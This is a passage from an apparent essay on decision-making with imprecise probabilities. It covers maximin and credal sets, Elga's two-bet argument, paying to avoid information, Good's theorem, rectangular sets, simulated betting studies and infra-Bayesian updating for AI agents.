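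A Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 0.4 can also choose it. Under that prior, backing tails, hedging, and any mixture of the two are each worth 2.4, and every other option is worth less. This is the least favourable prior in the set, meaning the one under which the agent's best option is worth least.

The minimax theorem makes this general. If the agent has finitely many basic acts and can mix them freely, and if its credal set is closed and convex, then

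max over acts of min over P of E_P(act) = min over P of max over acts of E_P(act).

It follows that the maximin choice is also a best choice under the least favourable prior. This can fail without mixing, as when maximin chose the fixed sum, which isn't best under any prior. If the agent can mix its acts and the set is closed, maximality and E-admissibility also permit the same acts. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the two rules can disagree if the set isn't closed, even with mixing.

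Maximin advocates therefore have to concede that, under these conditions, a Bayesian could make the same cautious choice in a single decision. Developers who want an agent to behave safely in one well-defined situation may be able to get that behaviour with a pessimistic prior.

But the right pessimistic prior depends on the decision. If the only basic acts are backing heads and backing tails, the least favourable prior is 0.5. Adding the hedge moves it to 0.4 without any new evidence about the coin. In Ellsberg's urn, a Bayesian should bet on red only if they give blue a probability of at most 1/3, and on "blue or yellow" only if they give blue at least 1/3. A probability of exactly 1/3 allows both bets, but each then ties with its alternative. If the two popular bets paid $99 instead of $100, maximin would still choose them, but no single prior would recommend both.

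The Bayesian can respond by treating the two choices as one. If both bets count and are settled by the same draw, red together with "blue or yellow" pays $100 whatever the colour, and so does blue together with "red or yellow". Maximin then ranks Ellsberg's pattern and its opposite equally. The choice maximin favours therefore depends on how choices are grouped into decisions, which is awkward for an agent that makes thousands of connected choices.

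Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts this dependence on context. He argues that a rational agent in such cases aims for robustness rather than avoiding unknown odds, and that what counts as robust legitimately depends on the other options. That seems right for the hedge, which is useful only because of how its payoffs compare with those of the alternatives. But it means that the least favourable prior is a tool for making one decision and doesn't represent a belief about the coin.

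The distinction matters in machine learning. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) train classifiers that produce credal sets, then use maximin to turn each set into one distribution. For common measures of error, this selects the member of the set with the highest entropy, where the kind of entropy depends on the measure. Their full method also concentrates on the largest losses. In one of their examples, the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, but the best report for limiting large losses is about 0.61 and 0.39, so someone who reads the output as the system's honest estimate would be misled. They report that the method reliably avoids catastrophic decisions and reduces average performance only a little.

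### Simulated bettors

Whether credal sets lead to better choices in practice is partly an empirical question. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024), in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, tested this with programs that bet on simulated coins. In each game, a program is given the results of four tosses, then bets on the fifth or abstains. A bet on heads costs δ, a random number between 0 and 1, and a bet on tails costs 1 − δ. A winning bet returns 1. Each test has 1,000 games with the same coin, whose probability of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the programs keep the results of every toss.

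In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis compare programs that bet on coin tosses. One program is a Bayesian with a flat prior, so it follows Laplace's rule of succession. The others have credal sets and use nine different decision rules. On average, the Bayesian made significantly more profit than any of the others. Some matched it on some coins, but none beat it. It was also the best at avoiding net losses, which is surprising because people often recommend credal sets for their caution. Programs that abstained early missed winnings that would have covered later losses.

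Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, ran 1,000 tests for each coin. The average numbers of choices per test when heads had a probability of 0.9 were:

| Program | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, flat prior | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Hurwicz, weight 1/4 on the lowest value | 869 | 131 | 0 |
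| Hurwicz, weight 3/4 on the lowest value | 850 | 112 | 38 |
| Maximin | 830 | 93 | 77 |

A program given the coin's bias would bet on heads whenever the price was below 0.9, which would happen in about 900 games. Its expected profit would be 410. On the same terms, the maximin program should make about 402 and the more optimistic Hurwicz program about 408, so the differences are small. Radzvilas and colleagues reply that small differences can decide a competition.

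The credal sets in the follow-up make these programs slow to learn. They contain priors ranging from one imaginary head and 99 imaginary tails to 99 imaginary heads and one imaginary tail. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the probability of heads still ranges from 0.2 to 0.984. If the price is 0.55, maximin abstains. Another program, which uses the probability in the interval closest to one half, bets on tails.

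The optimistic Hurwicz program did best among those with credal sets. In this game, it effectively bets on heads whenever the price is below the midpoint of its interval. After h heads in n tosses, the midpoint is (h + 50)/(n + 100), which is what a Bayesian would calculate after adding 50 imaginary heads and 50 imaginary tails to the data. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 8 of 9 tosses have landed heads and the price is 0.7. The flat-prior Bayesian estimates 9/11, or 0.82, and bets on heads. The Hurwicz program's midpoint is 58/109, or 0.53, so it bets on tails. The comparison is thus largely between a prior equivalent to 2 imaginary tosses and one equivalent to 100.

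Radzvilas and colleagues conclude that an agent must give up performance to represent its ignorance better. With Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, the loss may be small. When s = 2, the model starts with a wider interval than theirs but keeps Laplace's estimate at the midpoint. The optimistic Hurwicz program would then place the same bets as the flat-prior Bayesian, and maximin would abstain in only about three games out of 1,000. The model makes stronger assumptions about patterns of tosses, but the game doesn't test them.

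Changing the update rule made little difference. In the follow-up, programs using Dempster's rule performed almost identically to those using the generalised Bayes rule. That isn't strong evidence about Dempster's rule, because the designers had already built the hundred imaginary tosses into the mass function for the evidence. Peden and colleagues also tried discarding any prior that gave the evidence less than 0.75 times the highest probability given to it by any prior in the set. This narrowed the intervals but didn't significantly raise profits under the Hurwicz rule.

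The game also favours a Bayesian who learns quickly, because the coin never changes and the program is built to assume this. Radzvilas and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a badly biased prior would do worse than many of its rivals. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* objects more generally that claims about "better decisions" usually presuppose definite probabilities. The objection has little force here, where anyone can count the profits, but more for decisions such as whether to pause AI development, which nobody can repeat a thousand times to compare the rules.

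## Choosing over time: sure losses, consistency and unwanted information

The simulated bettors treated every bet as a separate decision. An agent with a long plan makes choices that build on one another, and a rule that looks sensible for each choice can produce a bad series. Depending on its decision rule, an agent with a credal set may turn down a sure gain, accept a sure loss, or even pay to avoid relevant information.

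### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga argues against credal sets with two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow:

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept bet A only | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Accept bet B only | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Accept both | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets. It decides on bet A first and on bet B immediately afterwards. It cares only about money, and its belief about H does not change.

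If H has probability p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p and bet B is worth 25p − 10. A Bayesian therefore accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so a Bayesian never refuses both.

Now suppose the agent's credal set gives H any probability from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If the agent judges the bets one at a time, maximality and E-admissibility both allow it to accept or refuse each one. It may therefore refuse both and get nothing, although accepting both would have earned it $5 for certain.

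Elga's argument has two premises:

1. A perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one bet.
2. No acceptable rule for choosing with a credal set ensures that the agent will do so.

Therefore a perfectly rational agent has a single probability for every proposition.

Elga supports premise 1 only by asking readers to picture someone refusing both bets. The premise doesn't follow from the rule against choosing an option when another is better in every state, because, as Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, the agent never chooses between "both" and "neither". By the time bet B arrives, the agent has already decided about bet A.

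### Can a better rule save the sure gain?

Elga defends premise 2 by going through the possible rules. Under the midpoint rule, the agent bets as if H had the probability in the middle of its interval, so it values a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. An agent that follows this rule doesn't pass up the sure gain, but if the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 0.45, it is odd for it to justify a price of exactly $45.

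In another proposal, an agent's choices narrow its beliefs. An agent that refuses bet A drops every distribution under which accepting it was the better choice. The remaining distributions give H a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent accepts bet B. Elga objects that an agent with unsharp beliefs about the weather would then become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, or of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket, even though what it wears is no evidence about the weather.

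Two further proposals let the agent's earlier choices affect what it may choose now, without changing its beliefs. The agent could plan the whole sequence, so that refusing bet A commits it to accepting bet B. Or it could remember its earlier choices and avoid completing a bad series, even if each choice in the series is permissible on its own. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and is offered bet B either after refusing bet A or without having been offered A. Her beliefs and the possible payoffs are the same in both situations, so it is hard to see why rationality would require her to accept B in only one of them.

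That objection is fair against a theory of rationality but much weaker against a design. A programmer can want an agent to keep track of its choices simply because the whole series turns out better. Without such a record, permissive rules also allow sure losses. For example, the agent may sell a ticket that pays $100 if H is true for $50, because some of its distributions give H a probability below 0.5. It may then buy the ticket back for $51, because others give H a probability above 0.51, and so lose $1 whether or not H is true.

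An agent can prevent this without memory by keeping what it has unless a trade is better under every distribution in its set. Each trade it accepts then raises its expected wealth under every distribution, so no series of trades can end in a sure loss. This remains true if the agent learns between trades, as long as it conditions every distribution on what it learns. However, such an agent refuses both of Elga's bets.

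This is a good reason to doubt premise 1. A Dutch book takes money from its victim, whereas an agent that refuses both bets ends where it began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an argument like Elga's would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. Missing a sure $5 is still inefficient, and an agent that did so often would fall behind its competitors, but for safety this matters much less than being exploitable.

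Premise 2 is false anyway. Suppose the agent follows maximin and predicts its own later choice. If it accepts bet A, then adding bet B guarantees $5, while holding A alone could be worth −$5, so it will add B. If it refuses A, then B could be worth −$7.50, so it will refuse B too and get nothing. It therefore accepts A and then B. Chandler proves that such an agent always takes at least one of the bets, provided it is sure that it will choose rationally later and remember what it did. An agent that follows E-admissibility or maximality instead may still refuse both, even with this foresight.

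In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that the argument does not rule out maximin, but notes that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

### Paying to stay uninformed

The earlier example of dilation shows how this happens. X is the claim that a fair coin lands heads, and Y is a claim whose probability is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. A witness will say only whether X and Y have the same truth value. Suppose a bet costs 0.45 and pays 1 if X is true.

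| | Before the report | After "agree" | After "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Lowest value of the bet, after its cost | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Choice under maximin | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

Suppose the agent has to hear the report before it can bet. At the start, its best plan is to accept the bet whatever the witness says, which is worth 0.05 under every distribution in the set. Accepting only after "agree", or only after "disagree", could be worth as little as −0.175. But once the report arrives, the agent refuses the bet. It doesn't carry out the plan it judged best, so maximin with the generalised Bayes rule lacks dynamic consistency.

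An agent that foresees this expects to get nothing if it hears the report. If it can bet without hearing it, the bet is worth 0.05, so it would pay up to 0.05 to keep the witness quiet.

An agent without foresight can do worse. It buys the ticket for 0.45, hears the report, and then sells the ticket for 0.15, because it might now be worth only 0.10. The agent loses 0.30 for certain. Foresight prevents this only if the agent expects the second offer.

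Ellsberg's urn leads to the same behaviour. A maximin agent values the bet on "blue or yellow" at $33.33 more than the bet on "red or yellow". Suppose someone offers to tell the agent, before it chooses, whether the marble is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, blue might have a probability of 0, while red has at least 1/3, so the agent will choose "red or yellow". Being told is therefore equivalent to holding "red or yellow", and the agent would pay up to $33.33 beforehand not to be told.

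In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye draws on Peter Wakker's explanation of why this happens. The agent violates the sure-thing principle because its preference between red and blue depends on whether yellow also wins. Learning whether the marble is yellow removes yellow from the choice, which reverses the preference behind the original plan. Anyone who uses maximin to justify Ellsberg's choices therefore has to accept this aversion to information or find a way to avoid it.

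### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns. One holds 8 black marbles and 2 white, and the other holds 2 black and 8 white. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

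If the agent doesn't know which urn the coin selected, black has a probability of 0.5 and the bet is worth 1. If it finds out first, the bet is worth 2.2 with the first urn and −0.2 with the second, so it accepts the bet only with the first urn. The option to bet after finding out is therefore worth 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.1.

The general proof compares two sums. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the things the agent might learn, and let U(a | Eₖ) be the expected utility of act a after learning Eₖ. Then

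Σ P(Eₖ) × max over a of U(a | Eₖ) ≥ max over a of Σ P(Eₖ) × U(a | Eₖ).

The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing the best act for each result, and the right side is the value of choosing one act now. The left side can't be smaller than the right, because an agent that may choose separately for each result can still choose the same act for all of them.

The theorem requires that the evidence not change what the outcomes are worth, and that the agent can tell what its evidence is. Telling someone who the murderer is just before they read *Murder on the Orient Express* violates the first condition. In one of Ye's examples, which violates the second condition, a clock hand points to one of four positions, and a glance only narrows it down to the true position and the two beside it. The agent can bet on odd or even, winning $0.40 if right and losing $0.60 if wrong. If the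 hand is at 1, the glance leaves 4, 1 and 2. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. It loses wherever the hand points, so a Bayesian who knew this would rather not look. A machine with a readable sensor log could avoid the problem, since the reading "4, 1 or 2" occurs only when the hand is at 1.

Good's theorem applies to each distribution in a credal set separately. In the coin case, a Bayesian who gives Y a probability of 0.9 would bet after "agree" and refuse after "disagree". This Bayesian values that plan at 0.225 and betting without the report at 0.05. One who gives Y a probability of 0.1 would do the reverse and value the report just as highly. It seems strange that an agent whose credal set contains such distributions would pay to avoid the report.

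Bradley and Steele explain this by treating the set as a committee. Each member would want the report only if that member were to make the later decision. But the whole committee will make it, and under maximin it will refuse the bet after either answer. Every member can foresee this, so they all agree it would be better not to hear the report.

### Rectangular sets

One way to restore consistency is to change the credal set so that it meets a condition called rectangularity, which Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains that the set must contain every combination of a distribution over the possible reports with beliefs the agent might hold after each report. The agent may pick the belief for one report independently of the belief for another.

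In the coin case, X could have a probability of 0.1 after "agree" if Y has a probability of 0.1, or after "disagree" if Y has a probability of 0.9. No distribution in the original set gives X a probability of 0.1 after both reports, because each gives Y only one probability. A rectangular set must include a distribution that does, and that distribution also gives X a probability of 0.1 before the report. The initial belief in X therefore widens from 0.5 to the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, and the agent refuses the bet both before and after the report.

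The agent is now consistent and has no reason to avoid the witness, but it has given up its knowledge that the coin is fair, which is a serious drawback. The repair also works only for a particular plan of what the agent will learn and when, so a different witness, or the same facts in a different order, may require a different set.

Yanç (2026) points out in *The Price of Relearning* that making a credal set rectangular has another drawback, because it can change the agent's model of the world. If a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, the same bias governs every toss, but the rectangular set allows a different bias after each sequence of results.

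Yanç's main concern is a more ordinary source of inconsistency, which is that systems that learn from data often rebuild their set of probabilities around the latest estimate instead of conditioning each member. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the system then receives a signal that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Conditioning gives an interval from 0.63 to 0.90, but the system rebuilds its set as 0.7 to 0.9. It can take a safe payment of 0.3 or a bet that wins 1 if the hypothesis is true and loses 1 if it is false. The lowest value of the bet is 0.26 under the conditioned interval and 0.4 under the rebuilt one, so a system that had planned to take the safe payment now takes the bet.

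There is no dilation here, and each step looks statistically reasonable. Yanç proves that rebuilding matches conditioning for every signal only if the interval keeps a constant width in log odds. A method whose sets narrow as data accumulate can't meet this condition. Whether the mismatch changes a decision depends on the payoffs.

### Committing to the first plan

An agent could instead leave its credal set unchanged and stick to the plan that was best at the start. Ye shows that more evidence is then never worse than less, even for agents that violate Savage's axioms. Evidence gives the agent more plans to choose from. For example, someone who can't check the weather forecast has two plans, to take an umbrella or leave it. Being able to check the forecast adds two more plans, which depend on what it predicts.

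Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves a similar result for maximin. The value of a signal is the best guaranteed expected value the agent can get from a policy that may use the signal, minus the best it can get from a single fixed act. This difference is never negative if the available policies include those that ignore the signal.

Information can have negative value if the agent can't ignore it. Suppose a bet wins 1 if a visible switch and a hidden one match, and loses 1 if they don't. The agent knows only that the switches always match or never match, and that the visible one is equally likely to be up or down. If the agent must bet when the visible switch is in one position and abstain when it is in the other, the expected value it can guarantee is −0.5, because the switches may never match. It could guarantee 0 by never betting.

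Iskandar thinks this safeguard is usually available in planning research, because analysts are free not to act on an inconclusive study. But freedom to ignore the signal isn't enough, since the agent in the coin case is free to accept the bet after either report and still won't. Iskandar's definition compares whole policies as evaluated at the start, so the guarantee applies only to an agent that will follow the policy it chose.

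Under maximin, information can also be worth more than it would be to any Bayesian in the set. Suppose there are two states about which the agent knows nothing, and two acts. Each act pays 1 in one state and −1 in the other. The agent can guarantee only −1 without information and 1 with it, so learning the state is worth 2. No single distribution makes it worth more than 1. (The excess disappears if the agent may choose between the acts at random.)

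Iskandar also applies the method to a choice between standard care and a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Removing all uncertainty is worth between £84 and £514 per patient, depending on the distribution, and £189 under maximin. An agent deciding how much to spend on an investigation would therefore get very different answers from the same evidence.

An agent that commits to a plan must sometimes act against its current beliefs. In the coin case, it accepts a bet whose worst expected value is now −0.35, only because it once planned to. Elga's question about Sally also applies here, and again it seems more troubling for a theory of rationality than for a design, since a program can store its plan and follow it. Making such a plan is difficult in practice, because it must cover everything the agent might learn. Twenty yes-or-no reports have over a million possible combinations,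 and the plan won't cover situations that nobody foresaw.

### Foreseeing later choices

The third way out is for the agent to predict what it will choose later and treat those choices as fixed. Odysseus did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast, because he knew he would jump overboard if he heard the sirens while free. An agent like this never makes a plan it won't carry out. Under maximin, however, this reasoning leads it to pay to avoid information.

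Bradley and Steele therefore recommend combining foresight with maximality. In the coin case, the agent knows it may accept or refuse the bet after each report. For the member that gives Y a probability of 0.9, hearing the report could be worth −0.175, 0, 0.05 or 0.225, depending on those choices, while paying 0.01 to avoid the report is worth 0.04. Neither option is clearly better, so the agent may do either.

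They prove that under this rule taking free evidence is always permissible, although paying to avoid it may be permissible too. The options permitted later always include the best one according to each member of the set. By Good's theorem, every member therefore has at least one permitted way of choosing after learning that it ranks at least as high as not learning.

This improves on maximin, but a rule that only allows an AI system to seek out evidence may not satisfy developers who want it to do so. Bradley and Steele doubt that any rule for credal sets can do better. They cite a 1993 theorem by Epstein and Michel Le Breton, which they take to show that an agent with credal sets can't both rank all its options and always welcome information. Rectangular sets avoid the problem only for the schedule of information they were built for.

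Of these repairs, a credal set with maximality and a stored plan seems best for an artificial agent. It keeps what the agent knows about the coin, and the plan settles the later choices that maximality leaves open. A Bayesian agent gets the same consistency from conditioning alone.

### Belief functions and ranks

An agent that uses belief functions with maximin has all of maximin's problems. Smets's agent, which converts its masses into ordinary probabilities whenever it bets, does better on Elga's test. Its masses stay the same between the two bets, so it accepts at least one of them, as a Bayesian would. But it also sets exact prices based on inexact evidence, which Elga objected to in the midpoint rule.

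An agent's bets can become inconsistent when it learns something. In the three prisoners problem, Dempster conditioning raises prisoner a's betting probability of having the pardon from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the jailer gives. He will sell a $100 ticket on his own pardon for $33.33 before the jailer answers and buy it back for $50 afterwards, losing $16.67 for certain. He may also want to avoid information. If he could buy such a ticket for $40 after the answer, he would, although he now considers that price too high. He would therefore pay up to $6.67 not to hear the answer.

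A theorem in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) explains this. An agent that maximises expected utility is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates like a Bayesian who has some view, perhaps a mistaken one, of how the signals arise. Such a Bayesian's present probability is always an average of the probabilities it might have later. Prisoner a's later probabilities are both 1/2, so they can't average to the present 1/3.

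Shafer would reply that Dempster's rule doesn't apply to the jailer's answer, but Ellsberg's urn raises the same difficulty. Red and blue both start with a betting probability of 1/3. If the agent learns that the marble isn't yellow, blue becomes twice as probable as red, and if it learns that the marble is yellow, both drop to 0. No average of these results makes red and blue equally probable. The agent could convert its masses to probabilities at the start and condition from then on, but it would then be a Bayesian.

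Ranks work well over time if we consider only belief. Suppose an agent believes A and is about to learn the answer to some question. At least one possible answer has rank 0, and the agent will still believe A if it hears that one. So it can't foresee that it will lose its belief whatever it hears, whereas the agent with the coin does foresee losing its precise probability. But ranks alone don't determine what the agent would pay for a ticket on A, or whether it would accept either of Elga's bets. Ranking theory avoids these problems only because it has no agreed rule for choosing, and any rule added to it, such as Giang and Shenoy's, would have to be tested in the same way.

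## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is true

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents in the real world, which will meet many situations that no one foresaw and where a stored plan doesn't help. It takes credal sets and maximin from imprecise probability and adds an update rule that keeps the agent to its original plan. Its main results are guarantees about how much reward an agent will collect when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely.

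Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, presents it as a solution to misspecification, in which an agent's prior gives the true environment zero probability.

### Why the truth is missing from the prior

An agent has to compute the predictions of many hypotheses at once, so each hypothesis must be simpler than the agent. An exact description of a world that contains the agent can't be simpler than the agent, so it can't be one of those hypotheses. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy added that a perfect self-model leads to paradox, because an agent that could look up its own next action could then do something else. The same problem affects an agent that rewrites its own code.

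A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubts that an agent must always be able to simulate the truth to learn it. Suppose a black box gives each network a number, which the agent knows is either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can find out which one the box reports by submitting a network of 100 points in which every pair is linked. The answer will be 100 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Another commenter replies that such cases are contrived, and that no set of hypotheses that people could write down and an agent could learn from would include an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though an agent may sometimes do well enough with an approximation.

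Realizability also fails when two learners share an environment. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors many times, and each assumes that the other picks moves with fixed frequencies. Given her assumption, Alice's best strategy is to count Bob's moves and play whatever beats the most common one. Her moves then depend on his, so Bob's assumption about her is false. If Bob learns the same way, her assumption about him is false too.

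Kosoy and Pathak (2026) write in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that a strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may lie outside that class, in which case two such learners can't both be right about each other. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad and natural class that contains its own learner. They consider it open, despite progress with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device. On AXRP, Kosoy objected that the agents would have to agree in advance on which oracle to use.

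### What a wrong set of hypotheses can do

Misspecification is sometimes harmless. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that its tosses are independent. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the predicted probability of heads converges to one half, which is the best prediction any fixed bias could give.

The rule does much worse if the runs double in length, with 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on:

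| Tosses so far | Heads so far | Predicted probability of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |

At the end of every run, the agent favours the side that is about to stop coming up. After 31 tosses, the next run is 32 tails, and the agent still favours heads for the first 11 of them. These stretches of wrong predictions get longer as the runs do, so the predictions never settle.

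A poor set of hypotheses can also make a Bayesian discard something true. Suppose a delivery robot considers two hypotheses about a building. Under the "quiet" hypothesis, a door is locked on 90% of mornings and the corridor is crowded on 10%. Under the "busy" hypothesis, the door is locked on 50% of mornings and the corridor is crowded on 90%. Both hypotheses treat these two events as independent.

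If the robot then finds a locked door and a crowded corridor every morning, this combination has a probability of 0.09 under the quiet hypothesis and 0.45 under the busy one, so the odds on the busy hypothesis rise fivefold each morning. After ten mornings the robot is practically certain of the busy hypothesis, so it gives a locked door a probability of only one half. It has dropped the quiet hypothesis for being wrong about people, even though that hypothesis was nearly right about the door.

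A Bayesian can repair this by adding a hypothesis that combines the good part of each. That is easy for one door and one corridor, but much harder if people react to the robot in ways that none of its hypotheses describes.

### A bet against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a bet in which misspecification costs money. There are two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor called Omega knows the answers and can foresee how its opponent would bet. Omega picks one question, and the opponent may bet yes, bet no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

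Bob is a Bayesian who gives each answer a probability of one half, whichever question Omega picks. He values a bet at 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so he accepts. Suppose he would bet yes on either question:

| Answer to question 1 | Answer to question 2 | Omega picks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Wins $1.10 |
| Yes | No | Question 2 | Loses $1 |
| No | Yes | Question 1 | Loses $1 |
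| No | No | Either | Loses $1 |

Bob wins only if he would be right about both questions, which has a probability of 1/4. His true expected result is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 per round. The essay calls this a Dutch book, though in a looser sense than usual, because Bob may win any single round but is almost certain to lose money over many rounds.

Ingrid, the essay's infra-Bayesian agent, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might pick the question. Her worst expected result is −$0.475 if she plans to bet on both questions and −$0.50 if she plans to bet on only one. Declining is worth $0, so she declines.

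Whether a Bayesian can escape depends on what he is willing to believe about Omega. Bob assumes that the answer is independent of his bet, and as long as he does, he will never decline to bet. If he gives yes a probability of p, betting yes is worth 2.1p − 1 and betting no is worth 1.1 − 2.1p, and at least one of these is always 0.05 or more.

But Bayesian reasoning doesn't require this assumption. Suppose Bob doesn't know how Omega makes its predictions, but gives probability q to the hypothesis that Omega picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, and the remaining probability to Omega picking at random. A bet is then worth 0.05 − 0.525q, so he declines if q is above about 0.095. Even if he starts with q at 0.01, each loss multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 1.5, so six losses in a row make him stop.

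The essay objects that Bob would be assuming an odd causal structure, since his bet would seem to influence the answer. The objection is weak because his bet is connected to the answer only through Omega's choice of question, and the story stipulates that connection.

Either agent could toss a coin to decide how to bet. If Omega can't foresee the toss, the agent will be right half the time and gain $0.05 per round on average. Bob values both sides equally, so he has no reason to do this. A maximin agent would toss the coin if it knew that Omega couldn't foresee the result.

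The bet therefore shows the danger of leaving predictors out of one's hypotheses more than it shows a flaw in conditioning. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't need a theory of what Omega is doing. But she also declines the bet when Omega picks at random, which costs her $0.05 per round.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a credal set and may describe only part of the world. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The credal set contains every distribution that gives this pattern probability 1, whatever it predicts for the odd-numbered bits. Those bits may even follow a rule that no computer could carry out. A Bayesian who averaged over the set would get a single distribution, whose definite predictions for the odd-numbered bits might well be wrong.

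The delivery robot could likewise adopt the hypothesis that the door is locked on 90% of mornings, without assuming anything about people. A crowded corridor would then not be evidence against that hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025) have similar uses in mind in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. A household robot may be able to describe its own movements and the objects it handles with fixed probabilities, but may need a set of distributions to describe the people around it.

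The agent can still have a prior over hypotheses. It then values a plan at

Σ prior(H) × (the minimum, over all P in H, of the plan's expected reward under P).

If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, the agent simply maximizes ordinary expected utility. If the agent has no basis for weighting some hypotheses against each other, it can merge them into one set and plan for the worst of them. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight.

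Alice can also use this approach against Bob. She can assume that he may play anything, and pick her moves at random with equal probability. Her average result is then zero whatever he does, provided he can't foresee her moves. But she won't exploit a Bob who always plays rock unless she also considers more specific hypotheses about him.

### An update that keeps the value of excluded branches

Conditioning every member of a credal set breaks dynamic consistency under maximin. Kosoy explains on AXRP that the best plan at the start often hedges between cases, but the agent has no more reason to hedge once it learns which case it is in.

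The infra-Bayesian solution is to carry forward the value of the cases that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a version for simple problems. The agent's belief state is a set of affine measures. Each consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a reward function f the value

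λ × E_μ(f) + b.

The agent still judges each option by its lowest value over the set. An ordinary credal set is the case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. When the agent learns E, it updates each affine measure as follows:

1. Keep only the part of the distribution in which E is true, without scaling it back up.
2. Add to the offset the expected reward that the agent's plan would have earned in the cases where E is false.
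3. Shift and rescale all the values together, so that a guaranteed reward of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 has value 1. This doesn't change how the options rank.

Take the earlier case of the fair coin and the witness, in which a maximin agent planned to pay 0.45 for a ticket worth 1 on heads, but refused once it heard whether "heads" agreed with the claim Y. Suppose the witness says "agree". Here are the values after step 2 for the two extreme members of the set:

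| | Y has probability 0.1 | Y has probability 0.9 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, from buying after "disagree" | 0.225 | −0.175 | |
| Buy now | −0.175 + 0.225 = 0.05 | 0.225 − 0.175 = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refuse now | 0 + 0.225 = 0.225 | 0 − 0.175 = −0.175 | −0.175 |

The agent buys the ticket, as it planned. It also keeps its knowledge that the coin is fair, which it would lose if it made its credal set rectangular.

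This works in general because, for each distribution in the set, an option's value in the remaining cases plus the offset equals the whole plan's value at the start. The options therefore rank as they did when the agent made its plan. If the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every option, so the rule reduces to conditioning. Aryal and colleagues confirmed in four simulated problems that their agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian when they gave it a single affine measure.

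The agent makes the same choices as one that stores its first plan and follows it. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who axiomatized maximin, described an equivalent update in 1993. The offset compactly stores what matters about the rest of the plan, but it depends on the agent's goals and on what the agent would have done in other cases. Two agents with the same evidence but different goals therefore end up in different belief states, and someone inspecting such a state can't easily separate what the agent believes from what it wants.

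### Regret against the worst case

Bandit problems, named after slot machines, are the simplest problems for a learning agent. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and gets a reward. Researchers usually assume either that each arm has a fixed reward distribution or that an adversary may change the rewards every round.

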